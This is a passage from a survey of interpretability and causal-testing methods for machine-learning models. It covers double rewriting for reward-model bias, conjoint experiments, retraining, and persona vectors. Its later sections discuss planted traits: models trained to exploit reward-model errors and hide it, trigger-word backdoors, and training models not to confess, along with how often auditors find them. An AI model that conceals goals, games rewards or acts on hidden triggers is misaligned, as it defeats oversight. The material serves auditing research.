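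Availability bias can also enter through the choice of proxy task, since explicit lies are easier to collect and label than subtle ones. If the engineer tests the lie detector only on explicit lies, good results on that task will hide the bias. The pragmatic view is more convincing when someone else chooses what the researchers have to find. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and another group, which didn't know the goal, tried to discover it.

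### How to measure the bias

Researchers could measure availability bias by running many such experiments and varying the kind of hidden concept. They could build 150 image classifiers that rely on known concepts, 50 each for local, relational and diffuse ones. Li and colleagues' method of combining two models would work for all three kinds if the second model can compare the positions of objects, for relational concepts, or predict how formal people consider a scene, for diffuse ones.

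Each reliance should change the classifier's score by the same amount, so that differences between the groups don't simply reflect stronger effects. Another 50 classifiers with no added reliance would show how often testers report one that isn't there. The reliances would be new, so an agent couldn't remember them from published papers.

Teams of people and AI agents would then investigate the classifiers with the same budget, without knowing which kinds of concept to expect. They would record every hypothesis before testing it, including those they abandoned. Other people would judge whether each edit was clean without seeing the classifier's scores. From these records, the researchers could estimate the chance of passing each step and calculate

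bias factor = (P(proposed) × P(clean edit) × P(passes)) for local concepts / the same product for relational or diffuse concepts

A factor of 1 would mean no bias. In the invented example, it is 0.576 / 0.12 = 4.8.

Fifty classifiers of each kind would easily be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the example, where testers confirm 58 percent of local reliances and 12 percent of the others. The margin of error on that difference would be about 16 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference between 58 and 48 percent would take nearly 400 classifiers of each kind.

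The results could also help correct the count of reliances found in ordinary models. If testers confirm 4.8 reliances of a kind they detect 12 percent of the time, the best estimate of the true number is 4.8 / 0.12 = 40. The typical error would be about 17, because the estimate depends on so few findings. The correction also assumes that reliances learned in training are as easy to detect as those researchers build in, which may not be true. The correction can't recover concepts that nobody proposes.

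Recording the steps separately would show what to fix. If most of the bias came from failed edits, researchers would need better editors or methods that tolerate side effects. If it came from the choice of hypotheses, better editors would help less than a better list of concepts. Researchers could draw up such a list by asking people to sort the photographs and explain their choices, before anyone considers which reasons would be easy to edit.

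## Estimating effects from imperfect edits and natural variation

Making a rude letter polite usually makes it longer, and a language model that does the rewriting may also correct the spelling. Tone, helpfulness and politeness rarely change alone in a text, so researchers who insist on edits that change nothing else can seldom test these concepts. They can instead accept side effects and estimate how much of the change in the output comes from the concept being tested.

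Much of this research concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to give answers that score higher. If the reward model gives more weight to length than to helpfulness, the language model may learn to write needlessly long answers.

### Rewriting a text twice

The easiest way to test whether a reward model values politeness is to compare the average scores of polite and impolite answers, but these answers may also differ in many other ways. Rewriting each answer avoids this problem but introduces the rewriter's own side effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for these by comparing two rewrites:

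1. A language model removes the attribute from a text that has it, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. The same model rewrites the result to restore the attribute.
3. The researcher subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's.
4. For texts that lack the attribute, the model first adds it and then removes it, and the researcher subtracts the second score from the first.
5. The average over all texts is the estimated effect.

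Suppose a polite answer scores 0.80. It scores 0.60 after a rewrite removes the politeness and 0.70 after a second rewrite restores it. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a naive effect of politeness of 0.20. But the original and the restored version are both polite, so the 0.10 difference between them must come from the rewriting. Comparing the two rewrites gives a corrected effect of 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Unlike a control edit, this correction doesn't require knowing what the side effects of rewriting are.

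The method assumes that the side effects are the same on average whether the model adds or removes the attribute, and that they do not interact with the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average when both assumptions hold, but they do not claim that they always do.

The first assumption also implies that side effects don't accumulate. Typo corrections don't, because a model can't correct the same typo twice, but it might make a text blander with every rewrite. If each rewrite lowered the score by 0.05 in the example, the true effect of politeness would be 0.15, and the three scores would still be 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70. The corrected effect would then be 0.05 too low. For answers that start out impolite, it would be 0.05 too high, so the errors cancel if the collection contains as many impolite answers as polite ones. A third rewrite that removes the politeness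 again would test for this, since it should score 0.60 if side effects don't accumulate and 0.50 if they do.

### What double rewriting found

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on a case where the true effect should be zero: whether a film review starts with a vowel should not affect its score from a reward model. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and had GPT-4o change the openings, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review with typos in 30 percent of its words scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after being rewritten to start with a consonant, and still −5.6 after being rewritten again to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimate that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the collection, adding more typos pushed the estimates from single rewrites and from raw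 averages further from zero, but RATE's estimates stayed close to zero.

In a second test, the researchers measured the effect of length on a classifier that judges whether a review is positive. They selected about 9,000 reviews and varied the selection to strengthen the correlation between being long and being positive. The raw difference between long and short reviews grew with this correlation. The estimate from single rewrites was near zero but drifted as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimate didn't drift. A third test used about 5,100 answers, selected so that helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. The true effect of helpfulness was unknown, but it shouldn't depend on which answers the researchers select, and RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant.

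For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than raw averages did. Some of the "length bias" that people attribute to reward models may therefore come from the data used to evaluate them. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice with this method costs about $60.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to test five habits of language models, with 100 pairs of answers for each. The models tested preferred answers with lists 89.5 percent of the time and wordier answers 60.1 percent of the time. Whether such a preference is a fault depends on what people want, so three people also judged each pair. People liked lists too, so the reward models' choices differed from the majority's in only about 15 percent of the pairs about lists. They differed in more than half of the pairs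 about jargon or vagueness. Language models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

### Side effects that follow the concept

Typos are an easy case for RATE because GPT-4o corrects them in both directions. But double rewriting can't remove a side effect that comes and goes with the attribute. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o rewrote a positive answer about a criminal justice degree to make it negative. It changed what the degree "is able to" do into what it "is unable to" do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o made the answer positive again, the score rose to 0.109. RATE attributes the whole drop to sentiment, although the negative version was also a much less useful answer.

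A rewriter may also change some texts more than others. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) reports that polishing with Llama-3.1-8B made rude messages read as 0.70 standard deviations more polite, but already polite messages only 0.22 more polite. If a researcher used this model to make answers more or less critical, it might soften the critical versions more, and comparing the two versions wouldn't cancel that difference. The changes were much smaller with Qwen3-14B, so a rewriter is worth testing before use.

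Some texts can't take on the attribute. When GPT-4o had to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, its rewrite was about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". RATE therefore suits attributes that a person can describe in an instruction and that most of the texts could plausibly have or lack, such as formality or complexity.

### Varying many attributes at random

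A factorial design varies all the attributes at random instead of holding all but one fixed, so the others are equally common, on average, with and without the attribute of interest. Social scientists use a version called a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between described options. To run one on a language model, a researcher lists the attributes, draws a value for each at random, asks the model to choose between the resulting descriptions, and repeats this thousands of times.

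The usual measure is the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) traces to a 2014 paper by Hainmueller and colleagues. For a change in one attribute from value a to value b, it is

AMCE = Σ p(r) × [Y(b, r) − Y(a, r)]

Here r is a combination of values for all the other attributes, p(r) is how often the design produces that combination, and Y is the average outcome, such as the probability that the model chooses the option. The sum runs over all combinations. If the researcher draws every attribute independently, the difference between the average outcomes for b and a estimates this sum, so the researcher doesn't need to test every combination.

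In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve language models each choose among five invented hotels 3,024 times. They randomized each hotel's attributes and its place in the list.

| Attribute | Effect on the probability of recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 |
| High price | −30.0 |
| Environmental certification | +11.6 |
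| Many reviews | +8.3 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 |

Being first in the list had about the same effect as a $12 lower price per night. The models' stated reasons only partly matched these effects. List position and the number of reviews rarely appeared in them, while the brand appeared more often than its small effect would justify.

An average effect can hide opposite effects. Suppose politeness makes a model 20 points more likely to grant a request in a short letter and 20 points less likely in a long one. The average effect is 0 if half the letters are short and 12 points if 80 percent are, although the model hasn't changed. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which holds some of the other attributes constant. In the hotel experiment, the penalty for chains was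 largest when the traveler was part of an environmentally conscious couple and disappeared for a business traveler.

The combinations also have to be plausible. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomized prices, ratings and positions for AI shopping agents, using changes large enough to affect choices but small enough to keep the range of products realistic.

Factorial designs work best for attributes that a researcher can state separately, such as a price, whereas politeness has to run through a whole letter. A language model could write letters with randomly drawn levels of politeness, formality and length, so that polite letters aren't longer on average. But this randomizes only those three attributes. If the model adds an apology to every polite letter, the estimated effect of politeness will include the effect of the apology.

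A related problem arises when a language model simulates a person. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) points out that the model has to fill in whatever the description of the person leaves out, and may do so differently for each treatment. For example, the model may simulate a different kind of customer when the customer receives a rude letter than when the letter is polite. This undermines conclusions about people, but if the hypothesis is about the model itself, what it infers from the letter is part of the letter's total effect.

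### When a clean comparison reveals the test

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. In one part of the study, each model ranked four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. This is about as clean as an edit can be, but the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked an open question about the request's purpose, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference.

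Vohra and Ravikiran then varied the quality of the applications along with the names, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level. The models called only 2 percent of these requests fairness tests and no longer gave ties. Across all formats, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a racial difference that remained after correction for multiple tests.

A null result is only informative if the experiment could have found an effect. The researchers therefore added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 positions at 0.48, but their estimate for a planted 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The design could also mislead when the names were not balanced across applications. In a smaller part of the study with reworded instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the gap shrank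 to 0.01 once the researchers corrected for differences between the two groups' applications.

### Matching texts that nobody edited

Researchers can also use existing texts that differ in the concept they want to test. To estimate how politeness affects a model's output, they label a collection of letters for politeness and for other concepts that might affect the output. They match each polite letter with an impolite one that is otherwise as similar as possible, then compare the model's outputs. The method requires no editing, so it suits concepts that people can recognize in a text but can't easily change. It assumes that the matched letters don't differ in anything else that affects the output. It fails if polite writers also argue more carefully and nobody has labeled the quality of the argument, or if the collection has no impolite letters similar enough to compare.

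To check such estimates, a researcher needs to know the true effects. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) obtained them from human edits. Editors rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion expressed about the food, service, ambiance or noise, which expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. For 99 percent of the edits, a majority of five checkers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. Changing the opinion of the food from bad to good raised a BERT model's predicted rating by 1.90 stars, while the same change for noise raised it by 0.75.

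Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. A simple form of matching, which picked another review with the desired labels, beat almost all the more elaborate methods. RATE builds on this editing approach but uses a language model instead of human editors.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human edits with texts from an artificial world whose causes they had specified. For job applications, for example, they decided how gender affects education and work experience, and how these affect a candidate's quality. GPT-4o then wrote a personal statement from the resulting values, a narrative template and an invented author. To change a concept, the researchers updated everything that it affects and had GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and author. They did the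 same for medical forum posts and interviews with nurses, and compared ways of estimating the effects on five models:

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Effects in the right order (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Match texts by a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match texts by their predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match texts by general similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |

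The second column measures how often a method correctly picks which of two changes has the larger effect. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the edits did no better than chance. On CEBaB, edits by language models had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps on CEBaB because human edits define the right answer there. In LIBERTy, the right answer comes from the process that wrote the texts, and the matched texts come from the same process. Each benchmark may therefore favor the method that most resembles how its right answers were produced, and neither shows which method is better for letters that real people wrote.

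The error of the best form of matching also depended on the model being explained. It was 0.16 for a model of the same type as the one used to find the matches, and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

### Learning from pairs in which unknown concepts change

Matching requires someone to name the concepts in advance. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. For example, three of the five concepts change between "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame".

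The method records a language model's activations for both texts and subtracts one set from the other, which removes whatever the texts have in common. It then trains a small network to rebuild these differences from as few parts as possible. If each concept has its own direction in the activations, each part should correspond to a single concept. A researcher can name each part by looking at the texts, then steer along it to see whether the output changes. The method is therefore suited to finding concepts that nobody has proposed.

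The method provably finds the right directions, apart from their order and scale, if the pairs are varied enough. For any two concepts, each must change in some pairs where the other stays the same. The concepts may still be correlated, and each pair may change all concepts but one. The proof also assumes that the model stores concepts linearly and that the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts.

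Suppose a change in tone adds (2, 1) to the activations and a change in length adds (0, 3). If some pairs differ only in tone and others only in length, both directions appear in the differences. If every pair differs in both by the same amount, every difference is a multiple of (2, 4), and the method learns one "concept" that mixes tone with length. If tone and length always change together but by varying amounts, the differences spread over a plane, and many choices of two directions describe them equally well.

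### Changing a concept by degrees

Comparing only two versions can miss an effect that rises and then falls. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) gives the example of a young person's brown hair turning gray and then white. A classifier may predict a higher age for gray hair but a lower one for white hair, which is fashionable among young people. Someone who compared only brown with white might conclude that hair color doesn't matter.

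They therefore edit an image in small, equal steps and average the size of the slope:

score = (1/n) Σ |slope of the output at step i|

Random fluctuations also produce slopes, so they shuffle the order of the steps 10,000 times and check whether the real order gives an unusually high score. They tested this on three classifiers of cats and dogs, two of which had learned from pictures where fur color matched the label. When they darkened the fur of one dog, both of these changed their answer, while the third, trained on ordinary pictures, did not. The scores were close despite this difference, at about 0.011 for the two biased classifiers and 0.010 for the ordinary one, so it is better to look at the whole curve than at the score alone.

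Graded edits of text are harder to interpret, because each level needs its own wording. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) compared seven tones, from sycophantic to threatening. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy ranged from 60.5 percent with the sycophantic tone to 73.0 percent with the polite one, but it didn't rise or fall steadily with politeness. Models may respond to tone this way, or particular phrases may have effects of their own. Testing several wordings of each tone would help distinguish these explanations.

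Side effects may grow with the dose, so a steady dose response doesn't rule them out either. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reports that stronger steering toward gratitude or a lack of control steadily changed language models' answers to questions that checked for the feeling. But at the highest strength, only 72 and 77 percent of the answers were still in a usable format.

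Graded edits can at least reveal side effects that are the same at every level. Suppose a letter scores 0.70, and its score rises to 0.72 when a model rewrites it without changing its politeness. The score then rises to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.81 as the model makes the letter more polite in equal steps. Rewriting alone accounts for 0.02, and each step adds 0.03. If each step also adds ten words, the 0.03 still includes the effect of the added words.

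### Combining edits with different side effects

A researcher can correct for those extra words by finding another edit that makes the letter more polite without lengthening it. Suppose one edit adds polite phrases and makes the letter ten words longer, while another replaces rude sentences with shorter, polite ones and makes it ten words shorter. The score rises by 0.10 after the first edit and by 0.06 after the second. If both edits change politeness equally and each word of length has a constant effect, the effect of politeness is the average, 0.08, and each extra word adds 0.002. The difference between the two results is useful here because the researcher has measured the change in length that causes it.

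Agreement among edits is evidence against explanations that apply to only some of them. If three edits each have a 30 percent chance of raising the score through a side effect alone, and those chances are independent, all three will do so 2.7 percent of the time. If all three share the same side effect, the chance is still 30 percent. Three rewrites by the same language model may all improve the grammar, so their agreement does little to show whether grammar raised the score.

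Adding a concept and removing it are also different edits. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) has a language model propose why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then adds the proposed behavior to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one. For one reward model, 45.6 percent of the behaviors GPT-4o proposed raised the score when added, 43.5 percent lowered it when removed, and 35.6 percent did both. So more than a fifth of the behaviors that raised the score when added did not lower it when removed.

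Passing both tests makes it unlikely that general polishing explains the result, because polishing would raise the score in both cases. Length could still explain it, since adding a helpful explanation makes an answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter. He and colleagues also train their own explainer on proposals that passed. This raised the share that passed both tests, but it could also teach the explainer to favor behaviors that are easy to edit, a form of availability bias.

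When edits meant to change the same concept give different estimates, at least one may have a side effect, or the model may not treat the concept as a single thing. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined how a user's opinion changes models' answers to moral questions. For eight of ten models, rewording a fairly confident opinion changed its effect by at most one percentage point. But rewording a hesitant objection changed the result for Claude Sonnet 5 by 20.2 points. In four of the nine models that responded to opinions, the effect didn't increase with the user's stated confidence. A single wording could therefore have given a reliable estimate for the opinion but not for the objection, and researchers would have to test a second wording to find this out.

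Even perfect agreement among the estimates can't identify politeness as the cause if every edit also changes something else in the same way. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that remain an equivalence class. A researcher can shrink that class by using methods with as little in common as possible, such as an edit by a person, an edit by a language model, and a comparison of matched, unedited letters. If all three rely on the same definition of politeness, any mistake in it will still affect them all.

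## Testing by changing what a model is trained on

A researcher may be unable to make a letter polite without also making it longer. They can instead train one copy of a model on thousands of polite answers and another on thousands of neutral ones, then compare the copies. The intervention is the choice of training data, so the researcher doesn't need to isolate politeness in any single text, as long as the two sets differ on average only in politeness. If the polite answers are also longer, the copy trained on them will learn to write longer answers, but the researcher can discard some answers so that the two sets match in length.

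In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used training to study character traits. They took questions about health, careers and car maintenance from earlier research and generated answers under an instruction to be evil, sycophantic (too eager to agree) or prone to making things up. The questions stayed the same, so the answers differed mainly in character. They then fine-tuned (trained a little further) two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on these answers.

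Models that learned a trait from one subject also showed it in the other two. Those trained on evil answers often expressed an intent to harm, while those trained on incorrect advice taken from earlier research almost never did. The evil models also kept their scores on a test of general knowledge, so a loss of ability can't explain the change. Ordinary helpful answers would have been a cleaner comparison, because incorrect advice has faults of its own.

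Su and colleagues came closer to that in another experiment. They trained a model on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger word, and on 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The trait then appeared strongly with the trigger and hardly at all without it. Both conditions use the same weights, so the difference in behavior can't be due to a difference between two training runs.

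### What to hold equal

Two separately trained copies should start from the same weights and receive the same questions, number of examples and training settings. The researcher also has to check afterwards that nothing else changed. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends testing whether each copy keeps its general abilities and still writes like the original model.

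They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show demographic biases when answering medical questions, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. The training data included cases without the relevant patient group, so that the model wouldn't learn to recommend low doses to everyone. Training the model to imitate biased answers damaged its medical accuracy more than training it to prefer them over unbiased ones. Wang and colleagues could undo much of the remaining damage by averaging the weights W of the trained and original models:

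W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained)

In one model with an age bias, the bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style were closer to the original at q = 0.8.

Researchers also need to train several copies of the model on each dataset, because two copies trained on identical data can behave differently if their random seeds differ. The seed fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In an invented example, three copies trained on polite answers refuse 30, 34 and 38 percent of a set of requests, and three trained on neutral answers refuse 27, 29 and 31 percent. The averages differ by 5 points, but a researcher who trained only one copy on each dataset could have found anything from a 1-point drop in refusals with polite answers to an 11-point rise.

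The standard deviations are 4 and 2 points, so the standard error of the difference is

√(4²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 2.6

With so few copies, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Eight copies of each kind with the same spread would reduce the margin to about 3.4 points. Testing each copy on more requests wouldn't help much, because it would measure each copy more precisely without showing how much copies vary.

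The seed may sometimes matter little. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to believe false facts about baking cakes, using three orderings of the data. The ordering had much less effect than the training method on how easily interpretability methods found the false beliefs. However, they repeated the training for only this one behavior.

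### Measuring the change inside the model

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait. If v is the vector, and h̄ is the model's average activation on a fixed set of prompts, training has moved the model along the trait by

shift = (h̄ after training − h̄ before training) · v / ‖v‖

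Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They fine-tuned models on datasets that expressed, to different degrees, evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and on datasets with other flaws. The internal shift along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the trained model showed the trait. But training produces both the shift and the behavior, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

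Researchers have since used such vectors to look for the training data responsible for a behavior. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) first checks that steering along a sycophancy vector can both raise and lower sycophancy, then measures how strongly the datasets from every stage of a model's training activate the vector. A high score suggests that a dataset contributes to sycophancy, but a fair test would remove the suspicious examples and train again. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports such a test. Filtering the data with vectors generally reduced evil or sycophantic behavior more than filtering with influence functions, an older method that estimates how much each training example affects an output.

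Some of these directions form very early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used vectors from earlier stages of training to steer the final version of Apertus-8B, a base model not yet trained to act as an assistant. A sycophancy vector from about 0.2 percent of the way through training raised the model's sycophancy score by 4.7 points. For another trait, a vector from the same stage raised that trait's score by only 0.09 points, while one from the final model raised it by 11.3. All the vectors came from one training run, so the results show when a usable direction appeared but not which texts produced it.

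### Planting a trait to test the tools

Researchers can also train a known trait into a model and see whether an interpretability method finds it, as Li and colleagues did with vision models to test SAIA. Language models with planted traits are called model organisms.

In an influential example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recount in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) that four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The teams' methods included inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, but the result doesn't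 show how much interpretability contributed, because a team can also discover a planted trait by searching the training data.

A single model can't show how well a tool works in general, and human teams can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, using two ways of teaching each behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. With a tool that collected many of the model's continuations of raw text, which requires no access to activations, it succeeded 58.0 percent of the time. Adding a sparse autoencoder helped little overall.

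*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger collection of 720 models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. When models explained their rule honestly, no interpretability tool did better than asking the model. When models gave no explanation or a false one, measuring how sensitive the decision was to each fact improved an agent's predictions of new decisions by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

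*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) appears to cover the most behaviors and facts, with 8,592 of each in its training data. Chen, Lin and Shao stored each one as a separate change to the weights of Qwen3-14B, and trained another copy of the model to describe what such a change had taught. When this copy made 100 attempts to describe each new change, at least one description was correct for 16 percent of behaviors and 2 percent of facts.

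These tests are informative only if the model has the trait. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed. A tool's failure to find a trait in one of the other six might be weak evidence about how well the tool works.

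### Are diffuse traits harder to find?

No published collection seems to compare narrow and diffuse traits at equal strength, but AuditBench offers some evidence. Its agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond just by chatting with the models, because these traits show up in ordinary answers. One model opposed AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs, or 8 of 16 when it was given a sparse autoencoder.

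Other behaviors don't fit this pattern. Agreeing with users who are wrong can happen in almost any conversation, yet the agent identified it in only 17 of 64 runs. It identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64, although that model withheld information only when users might harm animals. Some diffuse traits are easier to detect than narrow ones, but an investigator still has to recognize what the answers have in common.

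Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Introspection Adapters*, where they studied a copy of the model with the hidden objective. They had trained 682 models to have known behaviors, then trained one small set of additional weights that makes such models describe what they learned. With these weights added, the copy reported 16 of its 52 specific habits, compared with 2 without them. It never reported that its goal was to score well with reward models. This may be partly because each model used to train the weights had only one behavior to report. Models with the added weights also often report behaviors they don't have.

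### Planted traits may be unrealistically easy to find

A planted trait usually comes from brief training on one subject, whereas a model may pick up a natural one from many kinds of data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on unrelated web text and compared the activations at the first five tokens. The differences alone often revealed the subject of the narrow training. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the differences were associated with words such as "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

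Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated texts into the training data removed most of it. Szablewski and colleagues found this remedy less reliable. They compared eight pairs of models using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the trait substantially harder to find in two pairs and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

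They also matched their models for how often the trait appeared, so differences in its strength can't explain most of the variation. The oracle identified the trait 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating those models' answers. Working the trait into a normal stage of training also tended to make it harder to find. A tool's success on one model with a planted trait is therefore weak evidence that it would find a natural trait.

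Zhong and colleagues reply that failures are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a more complicated natural one. This is a good argument when planting makes a trait easier to find, but planting can also make a trait harder to find. Wang and colleagues studied 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens revealed more about the trait in models that had kept more of their general abilities. Among their own models with demographic biases, the relationship ran in opposite directions for race and gender. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several versions of the same trait, which helps show whether a success or failure comes from how the trait was planted.

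### A different model, and a costly one

Suppose a deployed model refuses too many requests, and a researcher suspects polite training data is causing this. Retraining without that data produces a new model. If the new model refuses less, the polite data contributed to refusals under that training procedure, but this doesn't show which activations produce refusals in the deployed model. The new model is the right one to study for a developer deciding what data to use next.

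Researchers can still use retraining to study the deployed model, by developing a method on copies with known traits and then applying it to the original. Shenoy and colleagues tried something similar with two AuditBench models. With their additional weights, a model reported its planted behavior in 22 to 26 percent of answers when the behavior was new. When the behavior was already part of the starting model, the rate was 8 to 10 percent, compared with zero without the additional weights. The method therefore also works on traits that a model already had, but considerably less accurately.

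Cost limits all of these designs. Fine-tuning usually changes only a small set of added weights, so it is affordable even for a model with 70 billion parameters. Repeating a whole stage of training is much more expensive, and outsiders can do it only if the developer has released the data. When the aim is to make a trait hard to find, models that learn the trait by imitation are a cheaper substitute, but they don't show what the original data would have taught. Small models are also cheaper, but their results may not carry over to large ones. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests, the rate of correctly describing new behaviors rose from 37.7 percent for models with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent for models with 14 billion.
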